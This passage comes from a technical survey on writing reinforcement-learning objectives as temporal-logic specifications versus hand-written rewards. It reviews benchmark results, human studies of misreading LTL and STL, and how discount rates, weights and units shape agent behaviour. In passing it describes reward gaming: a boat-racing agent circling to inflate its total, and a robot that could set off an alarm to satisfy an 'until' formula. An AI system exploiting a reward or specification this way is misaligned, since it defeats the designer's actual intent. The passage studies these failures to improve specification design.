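Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) tested ordering in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. They gave the agent the robustness of the whole trace as a single reward at the end of each run, and compared this with two hand-written rewards on a simulated three-joint arm. One assigned fixed values to reaching a goal and entering an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances. They searched a grid of weights for this sum and reported the best result.

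In the first task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and the tuned distance reward worked about as well as robustness. In the second, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order without returning to any of them. Robustness worked best by a considerable margin, and agents trained on the fixed amounts learned nothing useful.

Li and colleagues scored every agent by the formula's robustness because they considered the hand-written rewards ambiguous. This favours the agents trained on robustness. Their experiment with a real Baxter robot is less open to this criticism, because observers can see whether the robot puts a slice of bread in a toaster. The robot had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, then open it. With robustness as the reward, it succeeded in all ten trials, but with a hand-written reward it never learned when to open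 the gripper.

The hand-written reward had three weighted terms, including one for being close to the slot and one for being far from the toaster, so the weights mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues tuned them by hand because an exhaustive search was infeasible on a physical robot. They attribute robustness's success to its use of minimums and maximums, which direct the agent's effort to whichever clause is currently limiting the score. The minimums and maximums also make robustness sensitive to units. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so they had to rescale it by hand to make the clauses count equally.

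### Signal temporal logic in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on signal temporal logic mostly compare one formula-based method with another. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits a formula into subgoals, assigns each a time and rewards the agent for progress towards the current one. The paper compares this method with five others on ten formulas in each of five environments, measuring how often the agent satisfied the formula. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method succeeded 62 percent of the time, while most of the others stayed below 10 percent.

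They also removed parts of their reward to see which ones mattered. In the simplest environment, a point moving on a plane, the results were:

| Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Robustness alone | 11.7 |
| Robustness and a penalty for breaking prohibitions | 46.9 |
| The same, plus closeness to the current subgoal | 84.6 |
| Full method | 89.0 |

Robustness alone was a poor training signal here, and most of the success came from terms that Meng and colleagues added. The formula determines the subgoals but not the weights, which they set to 0.5 for closeness and 20 for each completed subgoal, with a violation penalty between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the environment.

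Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, object more fundamentally to maximising expected robustness, because an agent can achieve a high average by doing very well on a few runs and violating the formula on the rest. For example, a policy with a robustness of 5 on three runs out of ten and −0.5 on the others averages 1.15, which beats a policy that scores 0.5 every time and never fails. They instead use a reward machine with clocks to reward satisfaction of the formula. In their experiments, a signal had to rise above one threshold and then fall below another, stay within safe limits and, in the harder version, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Their agents satisfied the formulas more often than agents trained directly on robustness, and also achieved higher robustness.

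Jagabathula and colleagues report successful runs on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, but they compare most rival methods only by their features. Their one direct comparison is on the spacecraft, where an analytical controller exceeded the actuator limits and the trained policy stayed within them.

None of these three papers includes a hand-written reward as a baseline. They can show which method satisfies a given formula more reliably, but not whether the formula matches the designer's intent better than a reward would.

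Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) compare their method with an environment's own reward in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. In their grid world, an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. The environment rewards only opening the door, and the reward is larger the sooner the door is opened. Their reward machine, whose transitions depend on temporal formulas, also rewards picking up the key. On a 7-by-7 grid, agents trained with either reward averaged 0.97 on the environment's reward. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents trained with the reward machine averaged 0.98 and the others 0.20.

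There were only five runs with each reward. The published averages and spreads show that, of the five agents trained on the environment's reward, one opened the door in 20 steps and the other four never opened it. The successful agent was faster than the agents trained with the reward machine, which took 27 steps on average. So the environment's reward described the task well, but most agents never found the behaviour it rewarded.

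In a similar cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. The reward was 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, but some agents settled in A. When the researchers added a formula that ends the run if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, all ten training runs learned to reach B. The original reward already favoured B by five to one, so the extra formula helped the agents learn without changing the goal. A third experiment, on motorway driving, had no outside baseline, and how often the agents settled in the right-hand lane depended on the size of the penalty for staying out of it.

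Testing whether a formula matches the designer's intent better than a hand-written reward would require training agents on each until they stop improving, then having someone who wrote neither reward judge the behaviour. The toaster trials come closest to this, but they used only one robot and one hand-tuned alternative, so they don't show whether the hand-written reward described the task badly or just had the wrong weights.

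## Do people write and read specifications more reliably than rewards?

Supporters of temporal logic expect people to make fewer mistakes with formulas than with rewards, because they consider formulas easier to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. Several research groups have since run experiments with people, but none seems to have given the same participants both a temporal formula and a reward.

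### Goals against rewards

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) came closest to testing this in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course, and used three simulated tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to keep its battery charged. Half the participants wrote specifications and the other half predicted behaviour from them. Everyone worked with both goals and rewards.

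The goals were sets of facts that had to be true at the end, not temporal formulas. For a reward, participants filled in a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. They watched a video of the desired behaviour and tried to write a specification that would produce it. Rani and colleagues then ran two small follow-ups on writing:

| Study | People | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals (%) | Correct rewards (%) |
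|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8 | 46.7 |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 15 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

In the main study, participants' most common mistake was to list a fact that was true during the task but not at the end. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down before the end, and so asked for an impossible final state. The first follow-up added animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, and the gap shrank to 73 versus 67 percent, a difference of one specification out of 15.

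These participants were describing a sequence of events in a notation that only covers the end. A temporal formula can express the sequence, so it might well prevent this mistake, but nobody in the study saw one.

The tasks also made correct rewards easier to write. Nothing in them happened by chance, so participants only had to give the desired behaviour the highest total score. Of the 21 correct rewards in the main study, 16 contained more scores than necessary, but extra scores did no harm if they preserved this ranking. Participants never faced the scheduler's problem, where the choice between gambles depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

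In the prediction task, participants saw a specification and chose the matching video out of three. They chose correctly 42 out of 45 times with goals and 41 out of 45 with rewards. But rewards took about 80 percent longer to write, and participants rated their workload at 12.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 9.4 for goals. Large majorities found goals easier both to write and to predict from.

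### How people misread temporal logic

People can make mistakes with temporal operators that they cannot make with a set of facts. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) catalogued these mistakes in *Little Tricky Logic*, using four rounds of surveys. After a first round to collect questions, they tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating formulas into English, the three groups made errors in 23, 15 and 24 percent of their answers. When translating English into formulas, as people must do to write a specification, they made errors in 47, 28 and 47 percent.

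The most common mistake in writing specifications was leaving out "always". Without it, "if the red light is on, the green light is on" constrains only the first step. In reading, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 misunderstood "until". They thought "red until green" could be true even if green never comes on, but LTL requires green to come on eventually.

That misreading could substantially change how an agent behaves. Suppose someone wants a robot to stay in the workshop until the alarm sounds, and writes this with "until". The formula also requires the alarm to sound, so on a day without an alarm, a robot that never leaves the workshop violates it. If the robot can set off the alarm, it has a reason to do so, and a discounted "until" gives it a reason to do so early.

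Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found such mistakes even among people who knew LTL when testing them on the finite-trace version, which Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors use. The notation is probably part of the problem. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, found that people wrote more correct specifications with ready-made patterns than with raw LTL.

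Better notation did not help in the harder task that Siu and colleagues set. Their 62 participants saw a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win (making it "valid"), some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and, on average, got 45 percent right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

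Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were as confident when wrong as when right, although people more familiar with these methods scored somewhat higher. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

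In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to check specifications more carefully. They simplified the answer to valid or invalid and required two of their three groups to draw example routes before answering. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but those groups scored 66 and 67 percent and the third scored 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

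Both experiments asked whether a formula's clauses together ruled out every loss. This is a demanding standard, because overlooking a single losing plan makes the answer wrong, and it is harder than checking each clause separately. Neither experiment had a group that judged rewards, and such a group might have done even worse.

### How experts write rewards

Experts struggle with rewards, at least in the one task that *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied in detail. Thirty people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward has four numbers,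 one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A simple, correct reward gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97 percent of the experts added further incentives. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task for at least one placement of the food and water.

The main cause was that experts rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent would add the ratings up. One participant chose −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for only thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. If food and water are nine steps apart, rough arithmetic without discounting shows why. A step of eating gives 0.7 more reward than a step of drinking, and thirst returns after ten steps on average, so a visit to the food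 gains about 7. But the agent then walks back hungry and thirsty, which gives 1.3 less per step than drinking, or 11.7 less in all.

Trial and error caused a second problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one expert's discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over a million steps of training, while the submitted reward led to about 1,000.

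The discount factor mattered as much as the algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' time without hunger. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). One reward gave about 12,600 steps without hunger at 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8. These totals cover the whole of training, so they reflect both the behavior a reward favors and how quickly an agent learns it.

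A temporal formula might not have helped these experts. The task is to maximise a count of steps, but "always" scores the worst moment and "eventually" the best, so anyone writing a graded formula would have to build in some kind of average. People who write formulas also add incentives that the requirement does not mention, as Adalat and Belardinelli did when they rewarded upward speed in Acrobot.

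### Predicting what a number will do

A person can read the structure of a graded formula correctly and still not know how an agent will behave. If "eventually delivered" has a discount rate of 0.97, a careful reader can work out that the value of a delivery halves about every 23 steps. The reader may not see that the agent will choose a route 20 steps shorter than the safe one even if it succeeds only 55 percent as often. At a rate of 0.99, the shorter route would have to succeed at least 82 percent as often. A weight of 4 on one clause is even harder to interpret, because its effect depends on the other weights and on how far the agent can raise each clause's grade.

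No study appears to have tested whether people can make such predictions from a graded formula. The experiments on temporal logic used formulas that a plan either satisfies or violates, without weights or discounts. They therefore did not test the assumption behind the most attractive reading of the relocation objection, that a discount rate is easier to judge than a bonus of 40 points.

The nearest evidence concerns rewards and is discouraging. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 practitioners the same hungry-and-thirsty task and asked them to choose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Rani's participants did far better at prediction,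 perhaps because they had short videos to choose from and no random events to average over.

The practitioners' success rate rose to 93 percent when they also saw an alignment score, which measures how well a reward's ranking of sample runs matches an expert's. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs of runs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If they agree on five pairs out of six, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Participants already had the expert's ranking and videos of all 12 runs, so the score mostly saved them arithmetic. It should work equally well for a graded formula, which also gives each run a number.

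Choosing the numbers from scratch was harder. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. They could see how their weights scored 15 pairs of sample runs, but could not train an agent. Five worked without the alignment score and adjusted their weights 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20 percent of attempts. The standard error was also 20 points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. For the six who saw the alignment score, the landing rate was 63 percent after an average of 44 adjustments.

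Instead of predicting how an agent will behave, designers can train it and watch what it does, and language models now automate much of that loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, trains an agent on it and revises the reward based on the results. These rewards typically perform far better than human-written ones. Most are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly tune the weights, so a person no longer has to choose the weights but still has to judge the behaviour.

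People can also miss problems when they judge agents by watching them. Two of the benchmark's creators watched videos of the trained agents and rated how well they completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 for simulated humanoids and 0.36 for robots assisting patients. In one of the assistance tasks, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see in a video.

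## Which numbers are left to the author, and when do they decide behaviour?

In CartPole, a cart with a pole hinged on top moves left or right along a track. The agent has to keep the pole up and, in the version Adalat and Belardinelli use, bring the cart to a target position. They give the full specification as a worked example of their method. It consists of two formulas, "eventually always at the goal" and "always balanced", and six numbers.

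### The CartPole specification

Two of the numbers are weights, 2 for the goal formula and 4 for the balance formula. The grade of "at the goal" is the cart's position divided by the target position of 2, except that any position up to 0.01 gets a grade of 0. The grade of "balanced" falls from 1 to 0 as the pole's tilt grows from 0 to 0.209 radians. The sixth number is the fixed penalty for breaking a prohibition, here "always balanced".

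At each step the goal formula has the grade of the cart's current position, while "always balanced" has its lowest grade so far, which depends on the largest tilt so far. If the cart is at position x, to the right of the cut-off, and the largest tilt so far is a radians, the reward at that step is

x + 4(1 − a/0.209)

One unit of distance therefore offsets 0.052 radians, or 3 degrees, of largest tilt. The requirement does not set this rate. Moving from the centre to the target adds 2 to the reward at every later step, so in a long run the agent should accept up to 6 degrees of extra tilt to get there. If the two weights were swapped, it should accept up to 24 degrees. That is more than the simulation allows, so any tilt that does not end the run would be worthwhile.

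The scale of 0.209 is the environment's tilt limit in radians, rounded down to three decimal places. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard simulation, a run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians), when the cart's position passes 2.4 in either direction, or after 500 steps. The target position is part of the task, since anyone who wants the cart at position 2 has to specify it.

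The author chooses the two weights, the cut-off and the penalty, but only the ratio of the weights clearly affects behaviour. The cut-off hardly matters, because it changes the reward by at most 0.01 per step. The penalty has little effect in CartPole, because a pole that has tilted far enough to trigger it is about to end the run anyway.

The target position also sets the scale for the "at the goal" grade, which is the cart's position divided by the target. At position 2.3 the grade is 1.15, so the published formula gives a higher reward there than at the target of 2. Adalat and Belardinelli intend all grades to lie between 0 and 1, and capping this one at 1 would remove the extra reward. But the cart would still score as much at 2.3 as at 2, although they want it to slip neither backwards nor forwards. Their true-or-false version avoids this by requiring the cart to be within 0.1 of the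 target.

### Five kinds of constant

The numbers in graded specifications fall into five kinds:

| Kind | What it sets | Example | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount function | how fast value falls with delay | λ = 0.9 in "eventually delivered" | the author |
| Quality function | how much each part of a formula counts | the weights 2 and 4, the safety penalty | the author |
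| Threshold | where a proposition becomes true or its grade leaves 0 | the cut-off of 0.01 | the user or the author |
| Predicate scale | how large a change in a quantity counts as one unit of grade | 0.209 radians | the environment or the author |
| Time bound | the period in which something must happen or last | "within five seconds" | the user or the author |

Thresholds and time bounds have units, and a user can often say what their values should be. If the user says that a parcel must arrive within ten minutes, that limit is part of the requirement and no longer a free constant. Users seldom have an opinion about a weight or a discount rate.

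In *Video2STL* (2026), a method for training robots from videos, a vision-language model converts a video into formulas in signal temporal logic but must leave out all numbers. For pushing a cube, one formula requires the cube to move towards the goal, then be at the goal within a time h_goal, then lie still within a time h_settle. A second stage fills in the thresholds, time bounds and scales from successful runs of the robot. The designers still choose the weights of the two parts of the reward and how tolerant the fit should be, for instance by setting an upper limit at the 95th percentile of the successful runs.

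Constants can also be set outside the formula. The CartPole specification has no discounted operator, but Adalat and Belardinelli trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 in CartPole and 0.9 in the grid worlds. The value of a reward therefore took about ten times as many steps to halve in CartPole as in the grid worlds.

Two other groups have written specifications for the same cart. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), were worried about an agent that lets the cart drift slowly sideways until time runs out, which the usual reward permits. Their formula requires the tilt to stay below 2 degrees and the cart to stay within 0.5 of the centre, and repeatedly to come almost to rest. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wanted the cart to visit region A and then stay in region B. The three specifications contain these numbers:

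| | Adalat and Belardinelli | Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | Gómez Ruiz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | grade reaches 0 at 0.209 radians (12°) | below 2° | run ends at 12° |
| Position | target at 2 | within 0.5 of the centre | A from −0.7 to −0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Speed | none | eventually below 0.01 | none |
| Time | none | segments of 15 steps | 300 steps on the left, starting between steps 100 and 200 |
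| Weights or step rewards | 2 and 4 | none | 1, 2 and 10 |
| Learner's discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Many of these differences reflect different tasks, but the difference in tilt limits does not. All three groups want the pole upright, yet one limit is six times as strict as the others.

The rule that ends a run after 300 steps on the left also depends on the environment. The count starts between steps 100 and 200, so the rule can stop a run at step 400 at the earliest, and every run ends at step 500 anyway. With a threshold above 400 steps, the rule could never have applied.

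Balakrishnan and Deshmukh score the agent on segments of 15 steps, which adds a time bound that the formula does not contain. "Eventually almost at rest" effectively means "almost at rest before the segment ends". In their second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to come within 5 centimetres of a target within five seconds. They scored it on segments of 100 steps of 5 milliseconds each, so a segment lasted half a second and the five-second limit could make no difference.

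### How the count compares with a reward

The standard CartPole reward is 1 for every step. Its size doesn't matter, so the only free constant is the discount factor γ. If the pole falls after n steps, the return is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), ignoring the 500-step limit. Discounted "always not fallen" with λ = γ has the value 1 − γⁿ, which is the return multiplied by 1 − γ. So for balancing alone, the formula and the reward have the same single constant and rank all policies in the same order.

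The standard reward does not include a target position. For their comparison, Adalat and Belardinelli extended it to 1 plus a measure of closeness, which is 1 within some tolerance of the target and falls to 0 at a distance of 2.4. This reward has five numbers: the two reward amounts, the target, the tolerance and the distance. The specification has six, so using the logic does not reduce the count here.

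The specification also requires its author to decide how bad a small tilt is, which the extended reward does not. Under the reward, all tilts below 12 degrees count the same, so there is no rate of exchange between tilt and distance. The rate of 3 degrees per unit of distance exists only because the specification grades "balanced". In return, the grades give the agent a signal before the pole falls.

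The quadrotor is a better case for the logic. Its hand-written reward summed four penalties, with coefficients of 0.004 for distance, 0.0002 for orientation, 0.0003 for angular velocity and 0.0005 for speed. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh suspect that the reward's designers experimented extensively to find these values. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's own formula has three numbers: 5 centimetres, five seconds, and an angular velocity of at most 5 degrees per second. A drone operator could probably say whether 5 centimetres is close enough, but would have no way to judge whether 0.0003 is the right coefficient for angular velocity.

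A number that is easy to read can still have effects its author did not intend, as a few small examples can show.

### A discount rate as a deadline

The contradictory formula "always p and eventually not p" made an agent count steps before giving up p. Alur and colleagues also discuss the more general "eventually p and always q", where the same thing happens if the two parts conflict.

Suppose a robot has to guard a gate and also deliver a parcel to a room beside the gate. "Always at the gate" and "eventually delivered" conflict, because the robot delivers the parcel at the same step as it leaves the gate. If both parts use the same discount rate λ, the best step n at which to leave is close to log 0.5 / log λ, where the delivery's value, λⁿ, and the guarding's value, 1 − λⁿ, both equal one half. The last column assumes 50 steps per second, the rate at which the four-legged robot in *Video2STL*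 chooses its actions.

| λ | Steps at the gate | Value of the formula | Time at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.14 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.50 | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.50 | 14 seconds |

An author who raises λ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the robot a little more patient gets one that guards the gate ten times as long. The discount rate acts as a deadline, although the formula contains no time bound. That deadline also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer makes the controller run five times as fast and leaves λ at 0.99, the robot abandons the gate after 0.28 seconds instead of 1.4. Keeping the original time would require a λ of about 0.998.

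The author can't detect any of this from the formula's value, because the best achievable value is close to one half at every rate. In plain LTL every trace would score 0, so the author could at least see that the two requirements are incompatible. With discounting, the highest-scoring behaviour is instead a compromise between them that depends on λ.

The trade-off changes again if the room is farther away. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the robot needs five more steps to deliver the parcel after leaving the gate. Its best plan is then to leave at step 5 instead of step 7, giving up some guarding time to limit the delay in delivery.

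Separate rates do not give the author separate control over the two requirements. With a rate of 0.99 for the delivery and 0.9 for the gate, the robot should leave at step 18. If the author swaps the rates to make the robot favour guarding over delivery, it should leave at step 17, although the formula's value falls from 0.83 to 0.16. The departure time barely changes because the two quantities meet where λ₁ⁿ + λ₂ⁿ = 1, and swapping the rates does not change that equation. The one-step difference comes from rounding to whole steps.

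### A discount rate as an attitude to risk

In the next example a courier robot can take one of two routes. The first always brings it to its destination at step 10. The second brings it there at step 1 or step 30 with equal probability, perhaps because a door on the way may be locked. The specification is "eventually delivered" with discount rate λ, and the agent maximises the expected value:

| λ | Certain arrival at step 10 | Even chance of step 1 or step 30 | Better route |
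|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.865 | certain |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.471 | gamble |

The robot's choice changes at a λ of about 0.944. Below that, it takes the gamble even though it arrives at step 15.5 on average, 5.5 steps later than by the certain route.

This happens because λⁿ falls steeply at first and then levels off. At λ = 0.9, moving an arrival from step 10 to step 1 adds 0.55, while moving it from step 10 to step 30 subtracts only 0.31. For the same reason, the agent prefers any gamble on arrival times to a certain arrival at the same average time. An even chance of arriving at step 1 or step 19 scores higher than a certain arrival at step 10 at every discount rate, though only by 0.908 to 0.904 at λ = 0.99.

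Discounted "always" has the opposite effect. Its value when the rule is broken at step n is 1 − λⁿ, which rises steeply and then levels off. An agent that must break the rule at some point would therefore rather break it at step 10 for certain than take an even chance of step 1 or step 19 (0.65 against 0.48 at λ = 0.9). The same λ makes the agent seek risk in when it arrives and avoid risk in when it breaks a rule. An author who chooses λ to express how much promptness matters also sets how much risk of a very late delivery the agent will accept.

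A single reward of 1 on delivery, discounted at γ = λ, gives the same numbers as the formula. The constant λ therefore acts as a discount factor and has the same side effects as γ does in the reward.

A time bound replaces the curve with a cutoff. "Delivered within 15 steps" is worth 1 on the certain route and 0.5 on the other. If the bound is 5 steps, the values are 0 and 0.5, and if it is 30 steps, the routes tie. A user with a real deadline can state it, and the agent will take the right route for it, but a user who just wants the parcel soon still has to choose a number.

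Quality functions can also encode an attitude to risk. Almagor and Kupferman describe a controller that should replace an electric car's battery once during a trip of k steps. It can do this only at charging stations, which appear at random. Early replacement is wasteful, so a replacement at step t scores t/k. If the car passes a station and the controller never replaces the battery, the score is 0.

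Suppose the trip has ten steps and each step has a station with probability 0.3. Working backwards from the end shows that the controller should skip all stations before step 7 and use the first one it reaches from step 7 on. At step 6, for instance, a replacement is worth 0.6, while waiting is worth 0.613 on average.

The requirement in words is only that later replacement is better. The function t/k, its square and its square root all satisfy it. However, the controller should skip stations until step 8 with the square, but only until step 6 with the square root. All three functions rank the possible replacement times in the same order, but they differ in how much a later replacement is worth compared with the risk of missing the last station.

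### A unit as an exchange rate

Robustness in signal temporal logic takes the minimum of several margins, and the margins may have different units. Suppose a delivery robot must stay a certain distance from people and below a certain speed. It has two plans, both of which satisfy the specification:

| | Margin in distance | Margin in speed | Robustness with speed in m/s | Robustness with speed in km/h |
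|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.8 m | 0.2 m/s (0.72 km/h) | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Plan B | 0.3 m | 1.0 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Plan B is better when speed is in metres per second, but switching to kilometres per hour makes plan A better, even though the formula and the limits stay the same. Under plan A, the robot passes people faster but at a greater distance. The choice of unit sets how much speed counts relative to distance, and in this example plan A wins whenever 1 m/s counts as more than 1.5 units.

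Changing a threshold can turn a satisfied formula into a violated one, but changing units cannot, because multiplying a margin by a positive number keeps its sign. Units affect only how the agent ranks plans that all satisfy the formula, or plans that all violate it. But an agent that maximises robustness relies on these rankings throughout training, and early in training most of its runs violate the formula.

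This problem is worse in the quadrotor formula, which compares a distance in metres with an angular velocity. If the program uses degrees per second, the largest possible margins are 0.05 for distance and 5 for angular velocity. Suppose the drone comes no closer than 2 metres to the target, which gives a distance margin of −1.95. Turning at 7 degrees per second then scores just as badly. If the program used radians per second instead, the drone would have to turn at about 117 degrees per second to score that badly. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh write that variables on different scales contribute disproportionately to robustness, and that this can make training erratic.

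Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, explain that robustness has no direct physical meaning when a formula combines different units. They suggest normalising the predicates by dividing each signal and threshold by a known operating range, so that all margins become numbers without units.

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a paper on searching for inputs that make a system violate its requirements, gives an example of why testers want to rescale margins. One requirement is that a car's speed must stay below 50 for ten seconds, or its engine must exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute at some time within 30 seconds. In one run the top speed is 5 and the engine reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute. The margins are 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the larger, 45. Next to engine margins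 in the thousands, 45 looks close to a violation, even though the speed stayed far below 50. The largest possible margin for the speed clause is 50, so dividing by 50 gives a score of 0.9, which correctly indicates that the run is far from a violation.

Normalisation removes the dependence on units, but someone still has to choose the ranges. In the delivery robot example, a speed margin of 2 m/s might count as 1. If the author then uses the corridor's width, 2 metres, as the range for distance, plan A scores 0.1 and plan B scores 0.15. If the author uses the reach of the robot's sensor, 5 metres, plan A still scores 0.1 but plan B drops to 0.06. Both ranges are defensible, but the first favours plan B and the second favours plan A.

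*Video2STL* takes its scales from data. It divides each formula's robustness by a typical size observed in successful runs, then compresses the result into the interval from −1 to 1 so that no formula dominates just because its values are large. The reward is the average of these results. This equal weighting is still a choice, and it makes the reward depend on how many formulas the vision-language model wrote about each part of the task.

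Adalat and Belardinelli normalise every proposition and criticise earlier work for not doing so. In CartPole the environment provides a natural scale for tilt, but in other tasks they had to pick one. For the arm in Acrobot they assume a maximum upward speed of 2. For Bipedal Walker, the proposition "smooth" has a grade of 1 at a horizontal speed of 0.12 and falls to 0 when the speed differs from that by 0.1.

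A walker that starts from rest is off by 0.12, so that last scale, 0.1, gives it a grade of 0 at the first step. "Always smooth" takes the minimum grade over the run, which then stays at 0. Since the formula counts as a prohibition, the fixed penalty would replace all other rewards for the rest of the run, unless the program exempts the first steps. With a scale of 0.2, the same walker would start with a grade of 0.4 and could still earn a reward for walking.

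## When does the choice of number make no difference?

Changing one scale from 0.1 to 0.2 determines whether the walker can earn any reward. Many other changes to a specification don't affect behaviour, and the strongest reply to the relocation objection starts from them. If every defensible value of a free constant leads to the same optimal policy, the choice between them is arbitrary but harmless. The constant's insensitivity range is the set of values over which the optimal policy stays the same, and an author only needs to pick a number inside it.

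### Changes that never affect the optimal policy

Multiplying the return of every run by a positive number a and then adding a constant b changes each policy's expected return from J to aJ + b, so the policies keep their order in any environment. Halving the weights and the penalty in the CartPole specification therefore does not change their order. The constant b has to be the same for every run, though. Subtracting 2 at each step from the standard CartPole reward lowers the return of long runs more than that of short ones, so the agent does best by dropping the pole as quickly as possible.

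Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a certain kind of progress bonus is just as harmless. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

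(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, which leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term with γ^T goes to zero if the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose its starting state.

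The grades in the Mountain Car run are 0.40, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.70. If the potential is 50 times the grade and γ = 0.99, the three moves receive bonuses of 7.23, −3.74 and 10.65. Their discounted sum is 13.96, which equals the discounted final potential minus the initial potential (0.99³ × 35 − 20). A car that hovers 95 percent of the way to the flag loses 0.475 per step here, whereas Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor gives it 47.5.

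If runs can end, every final state needs a potential of 0, which can make learning harder. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task in which the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, a step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, but a step into lava earns 0.5, because it ends the run and raises the potential from −0.5 to 0. An agent that continues to the goal collects the same discounted total in smaller amounts, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava, though an untrained agent might be drawn to it. The task also stops after 324 steps, which leaves a remainder of up to 4 percent of the largest potential.

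Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus for moves between states that is not potential-based may change the optimal policy. The boat-racing agent raised its total by circling, which a potential-based bonus would not have allowed. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can increase its discounted total by looping.

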